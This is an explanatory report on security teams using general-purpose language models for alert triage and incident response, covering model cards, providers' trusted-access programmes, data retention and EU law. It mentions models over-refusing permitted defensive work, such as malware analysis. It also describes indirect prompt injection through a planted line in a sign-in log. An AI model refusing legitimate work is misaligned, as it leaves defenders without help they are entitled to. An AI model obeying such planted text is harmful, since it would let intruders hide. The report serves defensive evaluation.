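# Using general-purpose language models for defensive security work when their providers document no such use

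## Defensive security work and the documentation a model could carry

Defensive security is the work of noticing attacks on an organisation's computers, finding out what the attackers did, and stopping them. In a large organisation, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) does much of this work. SOC staff read a lot of text, such as automated alerts, sign-in records, suspicious emails and fragments of code. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text quickly, and many security teams now use them for parts of this work. Often the model is general-purpose, meaning that its provider built it and offers it for many uses, not specifically for security. The provider may publish long reports on such a model without addressing whether a SOC can rely on it to close an alert. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has examined this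 gap in a review of providers' documents.

### One alert, from warning to report

Suppose an accountant in Leeds signs in to her company email, and twenty minutes later somebody signs in to the same account from São Paulo. Both sign-ins leave entries in a log. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a SOC feeds its logs into a SIEM (security information and event management) tool, which correlates them, checks them against rules and sends alerts to analysts. Here a rule triggers an alert because the two sign-ins are too close together for one person to have travelled between the cities.

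The alert proves little. *Unfamiliar Sign-In Properties* (Morowczynski and Lee, 2023), a public detection rule for a related warning, sets its severity to "high" but also lists a new device, location or browser as innocent causes. The accountant may also be using a VPN, which routes her traffic through another place. Somebody has to decide whether the warning is real, urgent or safe to close, which is called alert triage. In the usual arrangement, described in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), junior "Tier 1" analysts do the triage and pass harder cases up to Tier 2 for investigation. The most experienced analysts handle major incidents and look for attacks before any alert points to them.

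Most alerts can be false even when the detector is fairly good, because attacks are rare. The slides for the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* lecture give an example in which 1% of connections are attacks, and the detector classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of innocent connections correctly. Out of 1,000 connections, it flags 9 of the 10 attacks and 99 of the 990 innocent connections, so 99 of the 108 alarms, or about 92%, are false. Axelsson (1999) used similar arithmetic in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to argue that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system.

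A language model could help with the sorting by reading the alert, comparing it with the accountant's sign-ins over the past month, and drafting a verdict with reasons. Medina and a co-author at Microsoft describe using the company's Security Copilot assistant for roughly this job, separating true from false positives among alerts about sign-ins from places too far apart for the time between them.

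If triage doesn't rule out the alert, an analyst investigates it. In Microsoft's *How To* guide to risky accounts, the analyst checks whether the application, device, location, network address and browser are normal for this user, and looks for other accounts with the same odd features. A large download from a new location is a strong sign of compromise. The analyst also asks the user whether she recognises the sign-in, bearing in mind that an intruder may be reading her email. A model could write the log searches, arrange the results in a timeline and pull out indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as an address or a file's digital fingerprint, that a team can search for or block. To confirm that the user signed in from a new location because she was on holiday, the model would need access to her calendar or someone would have to ask her.

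Deciding how far to search is harder. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) call working out an incident's magnitude one of the most challenging parts of the response. They warn that a superficial search can leave the attacker active on other machines indefinitely. A model that stops at the first plausible explanation would produce a superficial search, though its summary would probably still be well written.

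The next step is containment, which means keeping the incident from spreading. For the accountant's account, this could mean resetting the password, ending all open sessions, or blocking sign-in. A model could recommend these steps or, with the right access, carry them out. A needless block may lock the accountant out on payday, while a mistaken all-clear may leave an intruder in place. When an administrator marks a user as safe in Microsoft's system, the software also clears the detections on that user and starts to relearn the user's habits, so the intruder's sign-ins might become part of what it treats as normal.

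After an incident, somebody writes a report of what happened for managers and sometimes for regulators or customers. Drafting it is an obvious job for a language model. But Nelson and colleagues want the team to preserve the integrity and provenance of its investigation records, so every statement in the draft has to be traceable to a real log entry.

### Model, agent and deployed system

Saying that "the model" does all this leaves out a good deal. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. If an analyst pastes the sign-in alert into a chat window, the analyst chooses the model's input and takes every action that follows.

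An agent is a model that acts through tools, and a harness is the software that runs it and passes on its tool calls. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes an example in which a model chooses named log queries, such as a timeline of alerts, and can also write its own. The harness runs the queries, and a model then summarizes the results and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. The prompt forbids inventing data, but a model could still invent it.

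The people who build the harness make many choices that affect the outcome. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave their agents search tools for Splunk, a widely used log-analysis product. They capped queries to the malware-checking service VirusTotal at three per question, and had the harness condense the agent's working history when it filled 90% of what the model could read at once. With a different cap or method of condensing, the same model might have found different things.

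The deployed system also includes the company's logs, the permissions on the agent's account, the rules about who approves what, and the analysts who read the output. Its authority is what it is permitted and technically able to do, from summarising text to changing production systems. A model in a chat window has almost no authority, but the same model in a harness that holds an administrator's credentials can lock out the whole finance department.

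Where the model runs affects who receives the logs and who controls the model's version. A provider runs a hosted model on its own machines, so the accountant's sign-in history leaves the company over the internet. The provider can also filter requests or replace the model with a newer version. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download and run on their own machines. A team that does this can keep the logs in the building and the version fixed until it decides to change it, but it needs the hardware and staff to run the model. The model may still decline some requests, since training can build refusals into the parameters. Many teams rent open-weight models from outside hosts, and the logs then leave the company as they would with any other provider.

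### What defender-specific documentation would contain

Providers usually describe a model and report its tests in a model card, which some call a system card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format as a one- or two-page record to accompany a released model, make clear what it is for and discourage its use where it fits badly. The proposed headings include the version, the intended uses, the out-of-scope uses, the measures of performance and the data behind them. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the section on out-of-scope uses.

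The two sample cards in the original proposal cover a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Each model does one thing, so a short card can state how well it does it. A general-purpose model does thousands of things, so even a very long card can omit the one a particular buyer has in mind.

Defender-specific documentation, meaning a provider's published statements on defensive use, would fill that gap for security teams. For the sign-in alert and similar cases, it would need to include roughly the following.

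- The intended tasks, and the tasks to avoid. "Cybersecurity" is too broad to be useful here, since summarising a sign-in log and deciding to close an alert carry very different risks.
- Measured accuracy on each task, with missed attacks and false alarms counted separately. In the Texas example, a model that dismissed all 108 alarms unread would be right 92% of the time and would throw away every attack that the detector had caught.
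- The rate of over-refusal, which is a model's declining of legitimate work because it resembles misuse. An analyst who asks what a malicious script does may send the same text as a criminal who wants to improve it. The figure needs a counting rule beside it. Kassianik and colleagues count a refusal when the model calls no tool and its text matches stock phrases of apology, inability or policy, or when the provider's content filter steps in. A model that simply gives a thin answer would slip past that rule.
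- Resistance to hostile input. Attackers write some of the text that a SOC reads. The browser description in a sign-in log, for instance, comes from whoever is signing in, who could put a sentence there stating that the login is an authorised test. Instructions hidden in material that a model reads, and meant to change what it does, are known as indirect prompt injection.
- The human review that the provider considers necessary, output by output. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, includes among its options for policymakers a requirement that people authorise consequential actions which an AI system initiates.
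- The exact version, with its settings and the type of account. Some providers run trusted-access programmes, which relax cyber safeguards for verified defenders, so two customers may meet different behaviour under one model name. Kassianik and colleagues kept separate results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models from before and after their account passed a verification check.

Even with complete documentation of this kind, the buyer would still have testing to do. A SOC needs to know how well a given system does a given defensive task compared with how the team does it now. The provider can't determine this alone because it doesn't know the company's VPN addresses, its log formats or how good its Tier 1 analysts are. Documentation would narrow down what the team has to test and indicate where to expect trouble.

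Provider reticence explains only part of the gap. GAO reported in November 2026 that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI. A provider that wanted to publish a triage accuracy figure would first have to devise its own measure, and its competitors could reasonably devise different ones.

### Why a test of attacking skill does not supply this

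Public evaluations of AI in security focus more on attack than on defence. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, finds fewer benchmarks for agents in cyber defence than for offensive capabilities. This emphasis is reasonable because developers and governments want to know what a criminal could do with a model, but it can lead a buyer to assume that a model able to break into a network must also be able to recognise a break-in.

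The inference has some merit. Cybench, a well-known set of attack challenges, includes digital forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and people who analyse malware do both. A model that failed all of these challenges would be a poor candidate for a SOC. The problem is how such tests define success. In the version that Kassianik and colleagues used, each challenge hides a "flag", a secret string of characters, and the agent succeeds if its submission contains the flag. The agent can assume that a solution exists, needs to find only one route to it, and gets three tries, of which a wrong submission uses up only one. The scoring also counts a refusal as a failure, so a low score may reflect a model's unwillingness to attack rather than its skill.

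The analyst has no such sign that the accountant's case is finished. If she finds three suspicious sign-ins, she can't tell from those whether there were three in total or forty. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests agents on this problem. The agent receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no hints, and has to write its own searches to find when the malicious events happened. Every event it misses counts against it, even if it has found others correctly.

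Defensive work also offers worse evidence than an attack contest. In *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) describe "fundamental differences" between attacking and defending operations. Real alerts may be false, late or missing, useful data sources are often unavailable, and what happened in an attack becomes clear only in analysis after the incident. In their planned benchmark, an agent must judge at regular intervals whether the activity so far is isolated or part of a campaign across many machines. It may answer "uncertain" when asked to name the type of campaign. In triage, that may be the best answer available because it sends the case to somebody who can find out more, but a capture-the-flag contest gives no credit for a well-judged "uncertain".

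Sommer and Paxson (2010) made this point before today's language models existed. They argued that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks on which machine learning had succeeded, and that this helped to explain why so few organisations used it for intrusion detection. Security vendors now make a similar case. SecurityBrief US, a trade news site, quotes the company Simbian as calling defence "fundamentally harder" because it means reasoning over noisy, partial evidence instead of acting against a known target. Simbian sells a harness for defensive work, so it gains if buyers believe that a model alone isn't enough. The argument also doesn't require defence to be harder, only that the two kinds of work reward different things, which makes a score in one weak evidence about the other.

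A test labelled defensive can still have this problem. Kassianik and colleagues also used Boss of the SOC, a public investigation exercise from Splunk with 31 scored questions. Each question has a known answer, a wrong answer unlocks a hint where one exists, and for 23 of the questions the agent receives context from earlier ones. Known answers make scoring easy, but the exercise's designers have already decided what is worth asking. With the accountant's alert, a large part of the job is deciding what to ask and when to stop.

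A team considering a general-purpose model will often find a model card with attack scores and little or nothing on triage, refusals of defensive requests or behaviour on hostile logs. When the provider has published nothing on these subjects, the team can turn to practitioners' accounts, controlled experiments, benchmarks and measurements on its own alerts. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has also published a case report on its investigation of a break-in in July 2026.

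## What providers' documents say about defensive use

The Cloud Security Alliance's August 2026 review compares sixteen open-weight models on six kinds of disclosure. Some of the models specialize in security, such as Cisco's Foundation-Sec and Trend Micro's Llama-Primus, and their documents discuss security work. For the general-purpose models, including GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Coder and Mistral-Small, the Alliance found nothing on defensive use, safety measurements or containment (how to confine the model once it is running).

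The review is a preliminary draft produced with help from AI. Its main finding, an absence of documentation, calls for some care because a hurried reader can miss a relevant paragraph. One sentence in a model card is enough to show that a provider has addressed alert triage, but confirming that it hasn't requires reading the card, the technical report, the licence and the provider's website. The finding is still plausible, and a team considering one model can check it for that model in an afternoon.

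### Downloads and disclosure

The Alliance also claims that the more widely a model is adopted, the less guidance its provider gives. It measures adoption by downloads. Over 30 days, the least-downloaded general-purpose model had 27,062 downloads and the most-downloaded specialist had 22,014. Every general-purpose model therefore ranks above every specialist, which appears to fit the claim.

The gap at the boundary is only 5,048 downloads, or about 170 a day. An automated test system may download a fresh copy of a model each time it runs, so one busy project could close a gap of that size. The counts also leave out everyone who uses an open-weight model through an outside host, and they don't show what anybody did with the model. Many people who download Qwen2.5-Coder presumably want help with writing code.

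A bigger problem is that the pattern would probably appear even if documentation had no effect on anyone's choice, because general-purpose models have more potential users than security models. The review also cannot test the relation within the general-purpose group, because none of those models' providers disclose anything about defensive use. The data do support the narrower point that a model's popularity is no sign that its provider has written anything for defenders.

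The models are also old by the standards of the field. Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, and a team choosing an open-weight model in late 2026 would more likely consider GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. A gap in an old model's card is weak evidence about its successor's card, so the team has to repeat the Alliance's check on the exact version it plans to run.

### The tests in system cards

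Companies that sell hosted models publish much longer documents, which give cybersecurity a prominent place. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports five tests of cyber capability, called ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tried the model on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights the same five tests except CyScenarioBench. These tests concern finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. None of them measures how well the model can pick out the alerts that matter from a large number.

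OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the company's general-purpose models in similar terms. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties safeguards to measured danger. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A SOC manager can learn from this that Astra is very capable and that OpenAI has strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, but not how often the model would treat the São Paulo sign-in as harmless.

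When providers write about defence, they often mean something other than a SOC's work. Anthropic lets Opus 5 users at every level of access search for vulnerabilities in source code, and presents this as support for defensive work. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the source code is missing. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (November 2026) introduces a specialised model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. In both cases, defence means finding vulnerabilities before criminals do and then fixing them. This is arguably the most valuable thing these models do for security, but developers and product security teams do most of it, while the SOC watches for attacks that get through anyway.

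General-purpose model cards contain some of the information a defender needs, but it is scattered. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model's cyber safeguards as similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so a team that already uses one of those models can expect the filters to treat its requests in roughly the same way. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has a section on prompt injection in agents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the card, covers that section. A good result on prompt injection is encouraging, but it applies to sign-in logs only to the extent that the test resembled them.

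Cards can also change after release. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added a note about updated alignment evaluations to the GPT-6 Astra card. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A team that cites a card in its risk assessment should keep a dated copy.

### Trusted-access programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both filter cyber requests to their strongest models, and both run trusted-access programmes. The rules for getting past these safeguards name SOC tasks more directly than the providers' other documents do.

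Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers under its terms of early December 2026. Defense Access, the tier for a SOC, covers security operations, malware analysis, incident response and writing detection rules, and is open to organisations and to individuals on paid plans. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission, and it allows each organisation up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and it allows each organisation up to 25 approved users. The US government helps review every application for this tier.

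An organisation applying for Defense Access gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. It attests that its staff use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the credentials that let software call the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December it must also use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using long-lived keys. An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

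An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists reasons for turning an organisation down. They include the legal environment in which it operates, the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. A genuine SOC could fail on the first two because of the country it operates in.

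Many companies hire an outside firm to run their SOC, and the rules for these firms are stricter. Anthropic requires a separate approval before a firm uses the programme on customers' behalf. In a managed service, the firm's staff must operate the model and review whatever the customer receives, and the customer may not see the raw output. OpenAI doesn't let approved users extend access to customers, and directs such firms to a separate partner programme.

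On the help page for its Daybreak scheme, as of the end of November 2026, OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with the Daybreak Blue tier for vulnerability triage, secure code review, malware analysis, detection rules, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red, available only to businesses, is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Red users can also get access to specialised models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval, and Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that OpenAI started with a small number of customers because of concern that the model could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands.

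For a SOC, the most important detail is that Daybreak Blue's effect depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models, it does so only if the organisation also has approval for Red. It has no effect on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. A malware analyst with Blue alone can therefore use either OpenAI's newest general-purpose model with its ordinary safeguards or an older model that refuses less. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had said it would open advanced cyber work first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users, to expand defensive use. By the end of November, among Blue users, only those whose organisations also had Red had access.

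Approval has no effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for the right people or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, Daybreak also has a switch that is off by default. Two analysts on the same team could get different answers from the same model if one of them forgot to turn it on, so the switch is worth checking before concluding that a model is unreliable.

### Permission and performance

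Together, the two companies' access pages come close to a list of defensive uses. The table gives the lowest access level at which each company names a task.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | Generally available models | Standard models, if "generalized blue teaming" includes it |
| Secure code review and patching | Generally available models | Standard models |
| Malware analysis | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
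| Writing detection rules | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Incident response | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |

"Blue teaming" is the industry's term for defending a network, and it is about as broad as "cybersecurity". Even so, the table shows that "no documentation" is too strong a description of these providers. Anthropic tells customers that they can triage security alerts with its ordinary models and don't need the programme to do so. The October version of the page also warned that Anthropic's safety classifiers (the automated filters on requests and answers) might interrupt malware analysis on those models. Documentation for defenders should include this kind of known limit on a specific task.

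The pages describe which uses are permitted, but a SOC also needs to know how well the model performs them. "You can triage alerts with this model" means that the filters should let the request through. It implies nothing about how many real attacks the model would dismiss, how it handles a log with a false statement planted in it, or which of its verdicts a person should check. Defense Access, the next tier up, has the same gap. It covers malware analysis in the sense that Anthropic expects to block less of it, and Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter refusals of permitted work while it refines its safeguards. Neither page gives an error rate for any task.

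Guidance also depends more on the tier than on the model. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* connects GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, with detection rules and incident response when describing it as part of Daybreak Blue, with safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work". The specialised models have the most explicit descriptions. *Daybreak Red*, a model card from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lists the uses of GPT-5.6 Cyber as vulnerability research, reproducing exploits and developing mitigations. The clearest statement of purpose is therefore for a model that few people are allowed to use and that is not intended for alert triage.

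### Who keeps the logs

It matters who stores a SOC's requests, because they contain other people's sign-in histories, internal addresses and sometimes passwords, and during an intrusion they show how much the team has worked out. The trusted-access programmes make it harder to limit that storage, because a provider that loosens its filters wants to watch more closely for misuse.

Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models. Those organisations may use the programme with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them. The rule was stricter in April 2026, when Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form stated that organisations on zero data retention were not eligible. OpenAI grants approval for Daybreak separately from zero data retention.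 A customer who has both and wants GPT-6 Cyber must also set up Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect patterns of misuse without showing staff the content.

The terms can change again when a company rents the model through a cloud provider. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf, for its own API, for Claude in Microsoft Foundry and for the versions it manages itself on AWS and Google Cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, and on the version that Google manages, the cloud company is the processor, and its documents apply instead of Anthropic's retention page.

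The biggest gap in the programmes is also on Bedrock. By default, Anthropic's programme requires that people can review what the automated safety checks flag. Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who already have an exemption from data retention. This is the opposite of the requirement on Anthropic's own service, where ordinary applicants have to accept retention.

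The planned solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records needed for detecting misuse in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page gives autumn 2026 as the goal for making this broadly available, but in early December the company still described general availability as forthcoming. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for the scheme get zero data retention until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all traffic to the models concerned for up to 30 days for automated checks. AWS doesn't share these records with the model's provider. If a customer lets Bedrock spread requests across regions, the records stay in whichever region handled the request, so a European company could have up to 30 days of security logs stored in a region it hadn't planned for.

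Using OpenAI's models through Bedrock keeps customers' data more separate from OpenAI, but the models available for Daybreak are older. AWS (2026) explains that customers needn't share data with OpenAI, that AWS keeps only the traffic its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and that customers may request zero data retention. At launch in August, the service ran in one region, in Virginia, and customers still had to enrol with OpenAI first. OpenAI lists two Daybreak identifiers for Bedrock, one for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for GPT-5.6 Cyber. It lists none for GPT-6 Astra, which Amazon also sells through Bedrock.

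On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, a customer in Anthropic's programme must instead turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location. The retention terms are the most detailed material these providers publish for defenders. They are precise enough for a lawyer to work with, but they go out of date within months.

### Why the gap exists

Anthropic and OpenAI have explained why they restrict cyber capabilities, but those explanations don't cover why the card for a general-purpose model has exploit scores and no triage scores. The reasons that follow are inference.

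The most likely explanation is that providers test what they need to know to release a model. OpenAI's framework requires it to test whether a model has reached the Critical level, because the result determines which safeguards the model gets. How well the model closes alerts doesn't affect that decision. This would account for the pattern in the cards better than a lack of interest in security would, since the companies plainly put a lot of effort into security testing.

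Providers probably also leave out defensive use because they market their models for general use. Anthropic writes that Sonnet 5 is not optimised for cyber work and that any skill it shows there likely comes from its general abilities. A company that didn't build a model for security has little reason to write a manual for that use, just as it doesn't write one for archivists or tax inspectors. The weakness of this explanation is that Anthropic did consider security, since it ran four cyber evaluations on Sonnet 5 to check for danger.

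Dual use, meaning that the same ability serves attackers and defenders, may explain part of this lack of documentation, but not all of it. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Anthropic gives a similar reason for tightening retention on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose capabilities can serve benign or malicious ends. A provider might be equally cautious about documentation, since a frank list of the intrusions a model tends to miss would help intruders. However, providers already publish scores for exploit-writing, which seem at least as sensitive, and an overall rate of missed attacks would give an attacker very little useful information.

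Providers also gain little from disclosure. If one published a 7% miss rate for triage, competitors could quote it in sales meetings while publishing nothing themselves, and a customer who suffered a breach might quote it in court. Even a good score would mean little because, as GAO found, there is no accepted way to measure such things. Some guidance may reach customers privately instead. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for those who protect essential services. Trainers presumably tell people what the models are bad at, but teams outside the scheme don't benefit from that.

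### What EU law requires

A legal duty could change these incentives, and one in the European Union's AI Act looks promising. Article 53 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. It must let those companies understand a model's capabilities and limitations well enough to meet their own obligations under the Act.

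An annex sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the types of system that can incorporate it, the acceptable-use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs, the licence, the technical means of integration, and information about the training and testing data. Nothing in the list is specific to cyber defence. The intended tasks come closest, but a provider could probably satisfy that item with a description as broad as "text generation and coding". The list doesn't include error rates by task or refusal rates.

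Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also run evaluations that include adversarial testing and document the results in detail. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they do not have to give it to the companies that build on the model.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act may entitle a security operations center to a model provider's documentation, depending on how the center uses the model. A team that builds its own triage agent may count as the provider of an AI system, because the Act's definition includes putting a system into service for one's own use. An analyst who pastes alerts into a chat window is only a user, and Article 53 does not entitle her to the documentation.

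The Act also exempts many of the models with the least detailed model cards. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and information on its use does not have to supply this documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Even without the exemption, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Coder, have until August 2027 to comply.

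## Why teams use general models: forum posts, interviews and usage logs

Security teams have adopted AI tools without waiting for providers to document defensive use. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which covers 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations, was produced for the training company SANS. It reports that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools: 36% have made them a defined part of their SOC's operations, and 43% use them informally. The most common approach, at 38%, is using a vendor's product without customisation. Another 31% customise existing tools, and 20% build their own. In *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (SANS Institute, 2025), 42% already used such tools "out of the box".

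These figures cover all AI and machine learning, including the detectors that security products have contained for years, so the share of teams using a general-purpose model could be well below 79%. The figures also don't measure testing. Crowley writes that most users work without consistent validation, but bases this on a question about whether AI is a defined part of SOC operations. A team can test a tool carefully without writing it into a procedure, or write a procedure that includes no test.

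Three smaller studies deal with language models specifically, using forum posts, one company's logs and a set of interviews.

### What analysts use the models for

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what security practitioners write about language models on Reddit. The researchers, at Arizona State University and TU Berlin, searched nine forums for 13 AI-related terms, read 1,703 posts from the relevant threads and kept 892, dated December 2022 to September 2025. Of those, 863 came from r/cybersecurity.

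Of the 410 posts that mentioned a tool, 248 mentioned a general-purpose one and 180 a security product, with some mentioning both. Part of this lead exists because the researchers counted posts that mentioned only "LLMs" or "generative AI" as general-purpose. Among named products, ChatGPT was well ahead with 90 posts, but Microsoft's Security Copilot came second with 40, ahead of the ordinary Microsoft Copilot with 30. Posters named 30 other security products, each rarely and half of them only once.

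The lead is wider among the 200 posts that described active use, where 103 mentioned general-purpose models and 37 mentioned security products. Among the 123 posts from people still evaluating tools, security products led by 58 to 28. Nath and colleagues attribute the difference to who makes the decision. An analyst can try ChatGPT on a small task without asking anyone, whereas a security platform needs a budget, access to company data and a manager's approval.

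People also discuss riskier work than they report doing. Triage and incident response came up in 139 of the 325 posts about uses, more than any other task. Among posts about active use, however, 18% concerned triage and incident response, compared with 28% for scripts and database queries, 26% for reports and other documents, and 6% for threat analysis. Only five posts described letting a model do whole classes of work unsupervised. In one, a chief information security officer (CISO) wrote that the company's system isolates machines and disables suspicious accounts by itself.

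Forum posts show what people choose to write about, and one enthusiast can write several. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence because it examines the questions that analysts typed while working. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other companies for attacks. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 volunteers sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4 through eSentire's web page. The model had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems.

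The largest group of queries, 31%, concerned commands. Analysts typically pasted in a command found on a customer's machine and asked what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, often in a few words such as "make this better", and 11% concerned code, scripts and search patterns. About 41% of interactions were single questions, and three-quarters of the 532 longer conversations contained only two or three. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the model lightly. The two most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users.

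Singh and colleagues matched 93% of the queries to at least one entry in the NICE Framework, a US catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills that cybersecurity jobs involve. This is good evidence that analysts used the model for work, but weaker evidence that the work was specific to security. The catalogue includes effective communication, so a request to polish an email counts as a match. The figure also does not measure whether GPT-4 answered correctly.

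Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether a file was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. That may be right, but limits on the information available to GPT-4 may also explain the low figure. eSentire barred analysts from entering confidential data, and GPT-4 couldn't look anything up, so it often lacked the information it needed to reach a verdict. An analyst who can't paste in the accountant's sign-in history has little reason to ask whether the São Paulo sign-in was an attack. GPT-4 also tended to point out suspicious behaviour when it explained a command, and often recommended follow-up steps, so an analyst could get something close to a verdict without asking for one.

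The interviews are more recent. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) spoke to 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers, CISOs and red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. Each participant listed possible uses for language models, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, sketched an ideal workflow, and then argued against it. The researchers recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation.

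Participants rated report writing and summaries highly on both scales, but most rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. The exceptions included a CISO at a company with more than 150,000 employees, who already had a language-model application triaging alerts like the accountant's.

This study can't show how common any of these uses is, because the researchers recruited only people with experience of language models, through their own contacts, LinkedIn and referrals. Most participants worked in Western Europe. The paper's reviewers also criticised its tables for marking a use as grounded in experience if even one participant had tried it.

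### Reasons practitioners give

Practitioners mention saving time more readily than any other benefit. Nath and colleagues counted 54 posts positive about efficiency and 10 negative. One senior analyst wrote that a model had cut the average triage time from about 45 minutes to under two. Speed alone is a poor measure of triage, though, because a tool can be fast without assessing alerts properly. Time savings on paperwork are easier to believe. A security engineer told Thurner and colleagues that their team was testing a model for writing incident reports, and later told them it had gone into production.

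Practitioners also value help with unfamiliar technology. One red teamer had to read a log from a Cisco wireless controller without knowing its format, so they gave the model the log and the device's documentation and asked it to work through the entries. A large SOC monitors equipment from dozens of manufacturers, and even senior staff don't know all of it.

In 20 posts, people reported that they or their organisations had tried specialised products and not adopted them, mainly because of cost and poor performance. One Reddit user complained that even light use of Security Copilot could cost as much as a full-time employee. General-purpose models cost money too. Another user pointed out that a few cents per query adds up when a SOC has many events to process. Price is therefore a much stronger reason to use a general-purpose model for occasional questions than for reading every log.

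Performance doesn't clearly favour the general-purpose models. Several interviewees found that the models often wrote faulty log searches, while one CISO praised the query writer built into their SIEM. A SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because it detected large encrypted transfers at night and had no information about the company's routine. A security product with access to the backup schedule might avoid that mistake. But as Thurner and colleagues note, vendors typically build such products on top of general-purpose models, and the products may inherit those models' limitations. A team that buys one could still lack documentation on using the underlying model for security work.

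Many interviewees also described pressure to keep up with competitors and attackers. "There's no turning back now," said one engineer, whose SOC was still in the early stages of using language models. This pressure gives teams a reason to adopt something quickly, which favours whatever is easiest to start using.

A team can keep its data in-house by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Almost all the interviewees agreed that on-premises hosting largely deals with the risk of leaks. Yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services such as ChatGPT in their SOC work, and only seven used a self-hosted model. One Reddit user thought that running a high-quality model locally would require data centres. Smaller models need less hardware than that, but the hardware requirement helps to explain why people recommend self-hosting more often than they do it.

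### Reasons inferred from behaviour

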